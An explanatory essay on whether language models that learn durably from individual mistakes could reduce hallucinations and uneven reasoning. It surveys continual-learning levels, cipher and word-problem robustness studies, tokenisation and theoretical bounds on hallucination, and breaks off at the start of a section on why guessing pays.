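# Could learning from individual mistakes remove hallucinations and uneven reasoning in language models?

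## What does it mean for a language model to learn from a mistake?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a vast body of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They write working software and solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they also confidently state false things and make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy.

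Some researchers and commentators think hallucinations and uneven reasoning have a single cause, which is that a released model cannot learn lastingly from its own mistakes as a person does. They argue that a model with this ability would gradually close its gaps as ordinary use exposed them. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the inability a "huge huge problem" in a popular blog post of June 2025. The claim's meaning depends on the sense of "learn", a word people use for several quite different processes in language models.

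### Learning before release

A language model contains a network of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

*The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a nursery rhyme to show how training works. The model receives the word "Mary" and predicts the next word. The training program compares the prediction with the real next word, "had", and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the weights to make "had" slightly more likely. Then the model receives "Mary had" and predicts again. Real systems work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so engineers call this next-token prediction.

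Pretraining does this at enormous scale. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts. In one sense, a model has therefore learned from a huge number of mistakes before anyone uses it. But a mistake at this stage is a failure to match the text, so the model also learns to match the text's factual errors.

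A pretrained model continues text well but does little else reliably. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes in its documentation that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions, so developers train them further. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, and the training process rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can mark the attempts, for instance by checking a sum against its known answer or running tests on a piece of code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described RLVR in late 2025 as the new major stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wrote that models trained this way begin to break problems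 into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth until something works.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the part of ordinary training that most resembles learning from one's own errors, because the model trains on its own attempts. However, the developer runs this training, using problems with checkable answers.

Using the finished model, which is called inference, normally doesn't change its weights. As Transformer points out, a user who praises or scolds a chatbot has no effect on its weights. One reason for keeping them fixed is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training tends to overwrite what earlier training stored. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Another reason is the risk of abuse. If a model updated itself on every message, whoever sent the most messages could control how it changed.

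Developers test a model at release and assume the results hold for every later user, which is justified only while the model stays the same. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, is about how that assumption fails once a system learns during use.

Developers still update products after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how they routinely fine-tune a model further or connect it to a database of recent facts, without repeating the full pretraining. Transformer therefore overstates the difficulty when it says that developers must retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material.

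### What counts as a mistake

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion weights, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter companion piece, reports that a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different titles for his dissertation, all wrong.

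In a reasoning error, by contrast, the model has the information it needs but draws the wrong conclusion. The Safety Report gives a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. One model answered "a sugar cube", even though its explanation noted that sugar cubes are white. A second model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, checked a pencil, a candle and coffee beans against the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean.

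The line between hallucinations and reasoning errors is blurry. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials, and other models answered as high as 7. They classify this as hallucination because the answer contradicts the user's own prompt. It could equally be called a reasoning error, since the model wasn't missing any information about the outside world. For learning from mistakes, the label matters less than the remedy. A single sentence can supply a missing birthday, but telling a model that DEEPSEEK has one D doesn't help it count the letters in the next word.

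A language model has an uneven capability profile, also called "jagged" or "spiky", when it does well on some tasks but poorly on others that people find similar or easier. The Safety Report, using evidence published before December 2025, described models that achieved gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Unevenness is a pattern across many answers, so a user cannot correct it in one message the way she might correct a wrong date.

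### One correction and the places where it could go

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the bridge in her town opened, and it answers 1931. She replies that it opened in 1937, and the chatbot apologises and repeats her date. Whether it has learned anything depends on where "1937" is now stored.

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by which part of their internal state, if any, changes with experience. This state, *z*, may include the conversation so far, stored notes and the weights. The system's response to an input *x* is drawn from the probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), so a change in *z* can change the answer to the same question. In a frozen system, level CL0, *z* never changes. The higher levels differ in which part of *z* experience changes.

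| Where the corrected year sits | Level | How long it lasts | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | CL0 | Not at all | Nobody |
| The current session | CL1 | Until the session ends | This user, in this conversation |
| External memory | CL2 | Until someone deletes or replaces the record | This user, or everyone who shares the store |
| The weights, changed during use | CL3 | Until later learning overwrites it | Everyone who uses that copy of the model |
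| The developer's next training run | Outside the levels | From the next release, if training picks it up | Every user of the new version |

An ordinary chatbot is already past CL0. The software sends the model the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the text "1937" is part of the input and changes the prediction. This is called in-context learning. The context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, can be very long. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, handled about two million tokens, or some 25 novels according to Transformer. However, performance can decay as the window fills, and a new session starts without the earlier conversation.

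At CL2 the software writes a note, such as "the bridge opened in 1937", to a store outside the model, then fetches it in a later session and places it in the context window. Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. The comparison is apt in that the note helps only when the software finds it at the right moment. Memory features in commercial chatbots work at this level, so a chatbot with one can retrieve the bridge's date a week later. Karpathy remarked in October 2025, also on Willison's weblog, that you cannot just tell these models something and have them remember it. This is true of the weights but not of products with a memory feature.

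At CL3, the weights themselves change in response to use (Pacchiardi and colleagues also count changes to how a system's parts connect). The model can then give the corrected year without retrieving it from elsewhere. Developers could update the weights centrally, so that one woman's correction reaches everybody, or separately for each user. Separate updates wouldn't need a full copy of the model for each user, because low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of extra weights on top of a base that stays fixed. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe changing the weights after release as a subject of research, and in-session learning and memory features as already in wide use.

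A correction may also reach a later model, though more slowly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists information from users among the sources for its models, so the message about the bridge may become training material for a successor. It would be one sentence in an immense collection, and the successor might still not answer 1937. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases from their levels, along with one-off fine-tuning started by a user, because neither is a continuous, automatic response to experience. Experiments in which a researcher fine-tunes a model once on a corrected fact therefore also fall outside the levels. They are still informative about CL3 because they show what happens to a model when someone changes its weights to fix an error.

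Sources disagree about which of these count as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and concludes that a model with a memory feature "can't actually learn from its mistakes". *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly. It describes each method by when the ability develops, where the system accumulates it and what drives the update, and treats changes to the weights as the classical case among several. The broader usage seems better for discussing hallucinations, because someone who gets a wrong date does not care which component was at fault. Durable learning is therefore a change that comes from an experience and still affects the model's behaviour in later, separate sessions. CL2 and CL3 can both provide it, but CL1 cannot. Continual learning is durable learning that happens during use, ideally without the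 loss of earlier abilities.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, suggests finding which component holds an improvement by clearing the context, removing the stored records or restoring the old weights, and checking whether the improvement survives. If the chatbot answers 1931 again once the user deletes its notes, the correction was in the notes.

### Four tests of a correction

To count as learning, a correction has to last. One right answer about the bridge in a later session is weak evidence of this, because the model might have given that answer without the correction. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends asking before the correction, immediately after it, and again after the system has gone through a further, controlled update. It also recommends comparing the results with those of an otherwise identical system whose memory the tester resets. The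 paper rates a short procedure of this kind above a long history of use with a single score at the end, because that score cannot show when an improvement appeared or whether it disappeared for a while.

It also has to transfer, meaning that it improves answers to questions other than the one the user corrected. In near transfer, a model that has learned that the bridge opened in 1937 should also give the bridge's correct age in 1950. In far transfer, the model becomes more reliable about other bridges, or more likely to answer "I don't know" when asked when an obscure bridge opened. A model could have perfect near transfer but no far transfer, and it would then need a separate correction for each of its errors. Testers check for transfer with held-out questions, which played no part in the correction.

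An update must also not harm the model's other abilities. This is harder to check, because the damage may appear anywhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model whose developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style and found that it brought up goblins more often. The systematic approach is to measure every ability again after every update and record the results in a table, with a row for each update and a column for each ability. Such tables can show a trade-off between two of the tests. *Physical AI* reports that on LIBERO, a set of robot tasks that a system learns in sequence, plain fine-tuning can beat specialised lifelong-learning methods at carrying skills forward to new tasks while doing worse at keeping the old ones.

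The correction must also be right. The user may have misremembered or been joking, or the chatbot's first answer may have been defensible because the bridge opened to trains in 1931 and to cars in 1937. A false year can still pass the other three tests: it can last for months, be used in every calculation about the bridge's age and leave all other abilities intact. It does more harm in shared weights, where it misleads everyone who asks, than in a single session, where it briefly misleads one person.

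## Why are language models strong on some tasks and weak on similar ones?

By 2026, researchers could measure how uneven models' abilities were, as well as collect examples of odd failures. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions taken from psychology. Google's two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall, but all the systems had broadly similar profiles. Semantic memory (general knowledge), language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Action planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. This similarity suggests that the unevenness has common causes, because accidents in each system's training would have given each one different weaknesses.

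The word "jagged" came to describe this pattern through a field experiment with management consultants in 2023. As *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recounts, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. They called the boundary a "jagged technological frontier". A footnote in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) credits Karpathy with the related term "jagged intelligence". Users can't tell from a good average score where a model is weak, and a small change in phrasing or formatting can move a question into a weak area.

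### Common tasks and common answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Decoding works the same way for a shift of 12 as for a shift of 13. But *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that a shift of 13, or rot-13, is far more common online because people in internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Shift ciphers are therefore a good way to separate how hard a task is from how often it occurs.

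In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same sentence encoded in rot-13 and in a cipher that shifts each letter by 12. It correctly decoded the rot-13 version as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It incorrectly decoded the shift-of-12 version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

The wrong answer is fluent English, which suggests that the model favors probable text. McCoy and colleagues argue that GPT-4 is a next-word predictor, even when people use it for other tasks. They therefore predicted that it would do better when the task is common in internet text, when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable. Their experiments supported all three predictions.

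| What GPT-4 had to do | What differed | Accuracy, more common case | Accuracy, rarer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decode a cipher | The probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | The probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

The same effect appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the steps for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

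Bayes' rule shows how a half-learned skill could produce such errors. For a coded message,

*P*(answer | message) ∝ *P*(message | answer) × *P*(answer).

Under a known cipher, only one sentence could have produced a given message. The first factor is therefore zero for every other sentence, so how probable the sentences are as English makes no difference. A network that has learned the cipher only roughly will in effect give some wrong sentences a first factor above zero. It can then output one of them because that sentence is much more probable as English than the correct one.

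Common and rare versions of a task could also differ in ways other than frequency. To control for this, *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) inserts artificial tasks into training data at chosen frequencies. One task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, as letters do in a shift cipher. Among models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights, only the larger ones learned the tasks when examples were rare. So frequency matters, but the number of examples a model needs depends on its size. Some gaps can therefore close in a larger model without anyone correcting them.

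Reinforcement learning also narrows these gaps. OpenAI used it to train o1-preview, released in September 2024, to work through intermediate steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the model many of the earlier tests. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse order. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, with accuracy on ciphers ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

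Better instructions can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that generates task instructions automatically. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions spelled out what to do with letters that pass the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already carry out the procedure but mainly failed to apply it, and written instructions could fix that without changing the models' weights.

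### Letters inside tokens

Tokenisation, the division of text into tokens, is the usual explanation for why models miscount letters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) gives the example of "strawberry", in which language models could not count the r's until recently. The model receives the word as one or more tokens, each represented by a number, rather than as a sequence of letters. The numbers don't show the spelling, so the model has to have learned from other text which letters each token contains.

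Companies also split words into tokens differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) finds that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude but five for Gemini or Grok. If tokenisation were the whole explanation, how a word is split should largely determine whether a model can count its letters.

*CharBench* (2025), which tests models on single-letter tasks, casts doubt on this. Accuracy at counting a letter correlated much more strongly with the number of times it occurred than with any property of the tokens, so part of the difficulty seems to be the counting itself. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a counting test made deliberately hard by using words with double letters, because a tokeniser may merge the pair into one token. But the target letter also appears at least three times in every word, which *CharBench*'s result suggests may matter more.

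The history of the strawberry question is directly relevant to learning from mistakes. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models answered it correctly by November 2025 when asked directly, but ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on slight variants. Gemini failed when the question misspelled the word with an extra r and included a distracting remark in brackets. The paper also presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained the models on this question.

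The researchers chose these few examples because they made the models fail, so the examples don't show how often such models fail, and newer models may do better. But if developers did train models on the original strawberry question, they corrected one famous mistake in the weights. That correction lasted, but it didn't carry over to a nearly identical question about "strawberry" spelled with four rs.

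### Rewording and irrelevant details

School mathematics is convenient for testing whether a model has learned a method or only the look of a question, because a tester can change the wording without changing the method. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school problems, into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times to make 5,000 questions.

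The new names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which scored 95.0% on the original 100 questions and 94.9% on the new ones. Smaller models varied more. Gemma2-9B, for instance, scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best set of 100 questions than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the overall decline in scores as a sign that models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that the study used the wrong statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the decline is not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

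Accuracy fell much further when problems included a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%, and that of the small model Phi-3-mini from 80.7% to 18.0%.

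The likely cause is that school problems seldom contain a number the solver doesn't need, so models learn to find a use for every number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving* (2026) supports this explanation. Filler text without digits had no detectable effect on accuracy, so the extra length is harmless. Filler with a number in it lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the misleading clauses lowered it by one and a half to two times as much. A good part of the loss therefore comes from having a spare number at all, and the rest comes from that number seeming relevant.

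Mirzadeh and colleagues showed models eight solved versions of the same question before asking the one with the irrelevant clause. Most models did no better than without the examples, although a few weaker ones improved a good deal. This result is discouraging for in-context learning, at least in the models of 2024.

How much of this remains in newer models depends on how the problem is changed. In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) reworded 130 harder problems in four ways each, keeping the numbers and answers the same. The accuracy of one model with 1.5 billion weights fell by over 11 percentage points. GPT-5 fell from 97.69% to 96.92%, a loss equal to one problem in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained slightly. By late 2025, therefore, plain rewording had almost no effect on the accuracy of the best models.

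Kirtane and colleagues did not add irrelevant clauses, but *DAGGER* (2026) adds them to mathematics problems in Bengali. Ordinary models that wrote out their steps lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy. Models trained for reasoning lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens. Reasoning training therefore reduced the weakness but did not remove it. The best of the reasoning models was Qwen 3-8B, which is small, so the result may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

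*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) found some of the most extreme swings with a still simpler question: Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, so how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is his sister too. The study used four pairs of small numbers and ran at least 30 trials for each combination of model, numbers and prompt. On average, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models were below 20%.

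The averages hide large differences between versions of the same problem. GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. The models could do the separate parts of the problem. When asked how many girls there were in the family, which has the same answer as the original question, most models were right almost every time. Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average scores, although the original question already called her "she".

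Nezhurina and colleagues also saw strong swings in DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that much stronger ones have since replaced. These older results are still useful for understanding corrections, because a model with such swings could answer the question about Alice's family correctly after a correction and still fail when the number of sisters changed.

### Skills that developers choose to train

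GPT-4 was already uneven in 2023, before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became a major stage of training, so RLVR cannot be the original cause. But it may have added a new kind of unevenness. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, described how it might have done so in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

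Sutskever gives the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second one. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises and brings back the first, and the two bugs can alternate indefinitely. He finds it hard to reconcile this behaviour with the same models' high scores on difficult tests.

Sutskever offers two explanations. The one he calls more whimsical is that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so that they miss basic things. The other is that developers pretrain on all the text they can get but have to choose which tasks to build for reinforcement learning. He suspects that they take inspiration, perhaps inadvertently, from the public tests on which they want a new model to look good, so the model does well on those tests but on few similar tasks.

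Sutskever compares two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agree that the second will probably have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first student, only more so. Patel points out that developers could respond by building a wider range of training tasks or by finding a method that gets more general skill from each task.

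Sutskever's account is informed opinion and he presents no experiment for it, but some of the figures from Kirtane and colleagues fit it. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 48% on their 130 harder problems and 95% on grade-school ones. Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft made by training Phi-4 further on worked solutions, scored 82% on the harder problems and 91% on the grade-school ones. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which also went through reinforcement learning, scored 83% on both. In total, the specialised training raised the score on the harder problems by 35 percentage points and lowered the score on the grade-school ones by 12.

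The case is only suggestive. Kirtane and colleagues capped answers at 14,000 tokens, so some long solutions to easy problems may have been cut off. The smaller Phi-4-mini lost less than one point on the grade-school problems after Microsoft gave it similar training.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the argument. It treats training as a fixed total amount of change to the weights, and proves that concentrating this change on some abilities must produce uneven gains. Prioritizing one ability then holds back the others, unless they share enough structure for an improvement in one to improve the rest, as they do for Sutskever's second student but not his first. The proof holds for the paper's mathematical model of training, and how much structure real abilities share is an empirical question.

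Even within a single task, a model trained towards a final result can learn some intermediate steps better than others. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* uses an artificial prediction task with two layers, in which the second layer depends partly on sums computed in the first. A network that learned the second layer also learned the first, but unevenly, and this accounted for some of its failures. Because the task was small, the researchers knew which intermediate quantities the network needed, which they rarely know for a large language model.

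Sutskever attributes all this to how models generalise, or apply what they have learned to new cases. He told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He argues that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

Sutskever accepts that evolution has prepared people to learn sight and movement, which may help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. He thinks evolution is a poor explanation for human ability in mathematics and programming, which did not exist for most of human evolution. He concludes that people have a better way of learning, although he allows that human neurons may also do more computing than researchers suppose. His comparison of people with models is looser than he makes it sound, because a fifteen-year-old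 has also had years of seeing things, handling them and being corrected that a count of words leaves out. Still, people seem to learn new skills from far fewer examples than models need.

### Is the unevenness partly in the yardstick?

Human abilities are uneven too. Most adults can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but cannot multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and nobody regards this as a defect in human intelligence. People call a model uneven because it fails at things that they find easy. Sutskever makes a related point when he says that "a human being is not an AGI" (an artificial general intelligence that can do everything), because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and learns what a job requires.

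McCoy and colleagues develop the objection furthest in *Embers of Autoregression*, arguing that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were humans, because every system carries traces of the problem that shaped it. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, does better on spatial memory tests than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on stored seeds. People have a blind spot in each eye because of how the optic nerve leaves the retina. On this view, a language model's failure to count letters is more like a blind spot than stupidity.

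The objection holds for some of the evidence. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is easy for people because they can see the individual letters, which a model can't. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* profiles systems on eight dimensions taken from the study of minds like ours, and a different set could give the same systems smoother or rougher profiles.

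It explains the paired tests much less well. The two ciphers that GPT-4 had to decode require the same procedure, and Alice's family has the same structure whatever its size. These experiments compare a model with itself, so the inconsistency doesn't depend on how humans perform. People also do worse on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as reciting the alphabet backwards, but they usually slow down and succeed. o1-preview did roughly the same when it used far more tokens on rare ciphers.

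Whether two tasks are similar only by human standards also matters less to someone who wants to use a model for human work. A consultant has to know which tasks she can hand over, and she judges their similarity by those same standards.

### Which causes more experience could address

Learning from mistakes is most promising for rare tasks. If a model is bad at a shift of 12 because it has seen few examples, more examples should help, and *Why Larger Models Learn More* shows that frequency has this effect. Learning during use could also cover problems that developers leave out of reinforcement learning. Programmers run into the two-bug loop whether or not any public test includes it, so a system that learned from their complaints would train on such problems even if no developer had thought to select them.

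Errors caused by irrelevant details probably belong here too. Nothing in the input hides the fact that small kiwis are still kiwis, and models with more reasoning training lose less accuracy when such details are added. But the training may have to be broad. In a related experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems that each had one extra relevant clause. The model became slightly better at problems of that kind and worse at problems with two extra clauses. Separate experiments are needed to test whether training on reasoning errors can do better.

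Tokenisation is part of the input format, so a model can't learn from experience to see the individual letters in its input. It can learn how particular words are spelled, or learn to write a word out letter by letter before counting. To remove the limitation, developers would have to change the tokeniser or have the model run a short program that counts the letters.

The bias towards probable answers is harder to classify. Training reduced it in o1-preview, but any system that learns from text will assign some strings lower probabilities than others, however much text it is trained on. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that make no probabilistic judgements, such as a module that runs Python code. A program can decode a cipher by following the same steps whether or not the result is sensible English.

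Poor generalisation limits how much a model can gain from correcting individual mistakes, even when their causes can be addressed through experience. A model could learn all 25 possible shifts of the alphabet one correction at a time. But there are infinitely many formulas like "multiply by 7/5 and add 31", so a model that needed a separate correction for each would keep making mistakes on new ones.

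## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

A rare formula follows rules that a model could learn, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them. A model that has never read the birthday can only guess or abstain, and most of the theory of hallucination is about why models guess here. But models also misstate facts that they get right when asked directly, and they sometimes contradict a text that the user has just supplied. Giving the model the fact doesn't help in these cases, because it already had the fact.

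### Writing a statement and judging one

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is in a sense harder, because a model that writes only true statements must in effect reject the false ones. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true statements of a certain kind from false ones, a model that writes statements of that kind will get some wrong.

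They divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. They assume that the training data contain no errors, which favors the model. They want to bound err, the probability that a pretrained model produces a text from *E*.

They then imagine a quiz called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the language the model learns from. The other half are errors picked at random. The model takes the quiz through the probabilities it assigns to texts. It counts as answering "valid" if it gives a text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and as answering "error" otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the quiz that it gets wrong, then

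err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often texts that the model rates above the threshold occur in its output and how often they occur in the language it learned from.

The proof treats the two possible quiz mistakes separately. Suppose the model accepts a false text. That text appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as high. Wrongly accepted texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

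Suppose the model rejects some valid texts, which make up a certain share of real language. The model must give roughly the same share of its probability, within δ, to texts below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that probability, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest goes to errors.

Nothing in this argument requires the model to predict one word at a time or to have a particular design.

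### Birthdays and facts that appear once

The same bound holds for questions about birthdays, with valid and false answers counted for each question. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If the training data hold no clue to someone's birthday, no quiz-taker can do better than a coin toss, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the model's error rate is at least 2 × 1/2 − 2/364, or 99.5%. This is consistent with the 99.7% error rate of a model that picks evenly among 365 dates. The calculation assumes that the training text always answers such questions with a date. If the answer in the text is sometimes "I don't know", a model that matches the text will give that answer about as often.

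Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing from a training set with a method devised by Alan Turing, which counts the items that appear exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen most of the species on her list only once should expect to keep finding new ones, but if she has seen every species on it dozens of times, she has probably found nearly all there are.

A question that the training data answer exactly once is called a singleton. If there are *N* training examples and |*S*| singletons, the singleton rate is sr = |*S*|/*N*. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

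err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E_c*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *c* is a question and min|*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* allows for an unlucky sample of training data. Suppose a training set has 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of them singletons. The bound is then 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ, or about 18% if δ is zero. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the bound falls below 8%, so the formula is informative only for large training sets.

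A model can also come close to this bound while still matching its training text. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple procedure that memorises every birthday in the data. For everyone else, it says "I don't know" as often as the text does and otherwise guesses a date at random, with each equally likely. In the example, its error rate would be about 20%.

Singletons matter because their number can be used to estimate how many other people's birthdays the model has never seen. The procedure above gets every one of the singletons themselves right, but a real model may also forget a date that it read only once, which would raise its error rate further.

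Some errors come from the limits of the model itself rather than from missing facts. Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s, predicted each word from only the two before it. Such a model cannot determine whether "lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the two endings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK in the same class. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

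### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model writes the texts above the threshold too often, reducing all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model toward such changes. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains.

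The link between calibration and hallucination comes from an earlier paper. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, studied a model that writes documents without any question to answer, and whose training documents each contain at most one fact. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ *MF* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*,

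where *n* is the number of training documents and *MF* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. One of their examples is a post about Alexa Wilkins, who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a place called Salumeria. If half of all such posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model writes about will be invented.

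The theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references to books and articles, although these are among the most notorious hallucinations. Authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and several indexes repeat them, so most references appear more than once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may not have enough capacity to store every title. They also see no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, because it follows rules.

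Their result assumes that the unseen facts are roughly equally likely, given what the model has read. If people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess well. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, shows how much this assumption matters. If the unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but some of the true ones may be much more common than others, the error term grows with the size of the training set, and the bound becomes uninformative when the set is large enough. If the statements are also equally common on average, the error term no longer depends on the size of the training set. A calibrated model must then hallucinate whenever the share of facts missing from training exceeds the error term.

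The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is narrower than the title suggests. Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system doesn't contradict either theorem, because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text and so isn't calibrated in the required sense.

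Calibration can also mean that a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the questions where it is 90% sure. Such a model can still decline to answer when it is unsure. The theorems rule out a model that never hallucinates and also reproduces the statistics of its training text, but they don't rule out one that can tell when it doesn't know the answer. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call errors on one-off facts unavoidable, but they mean errors that arise in pretraining, which later training can in principle remove.

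### Why guessing pays

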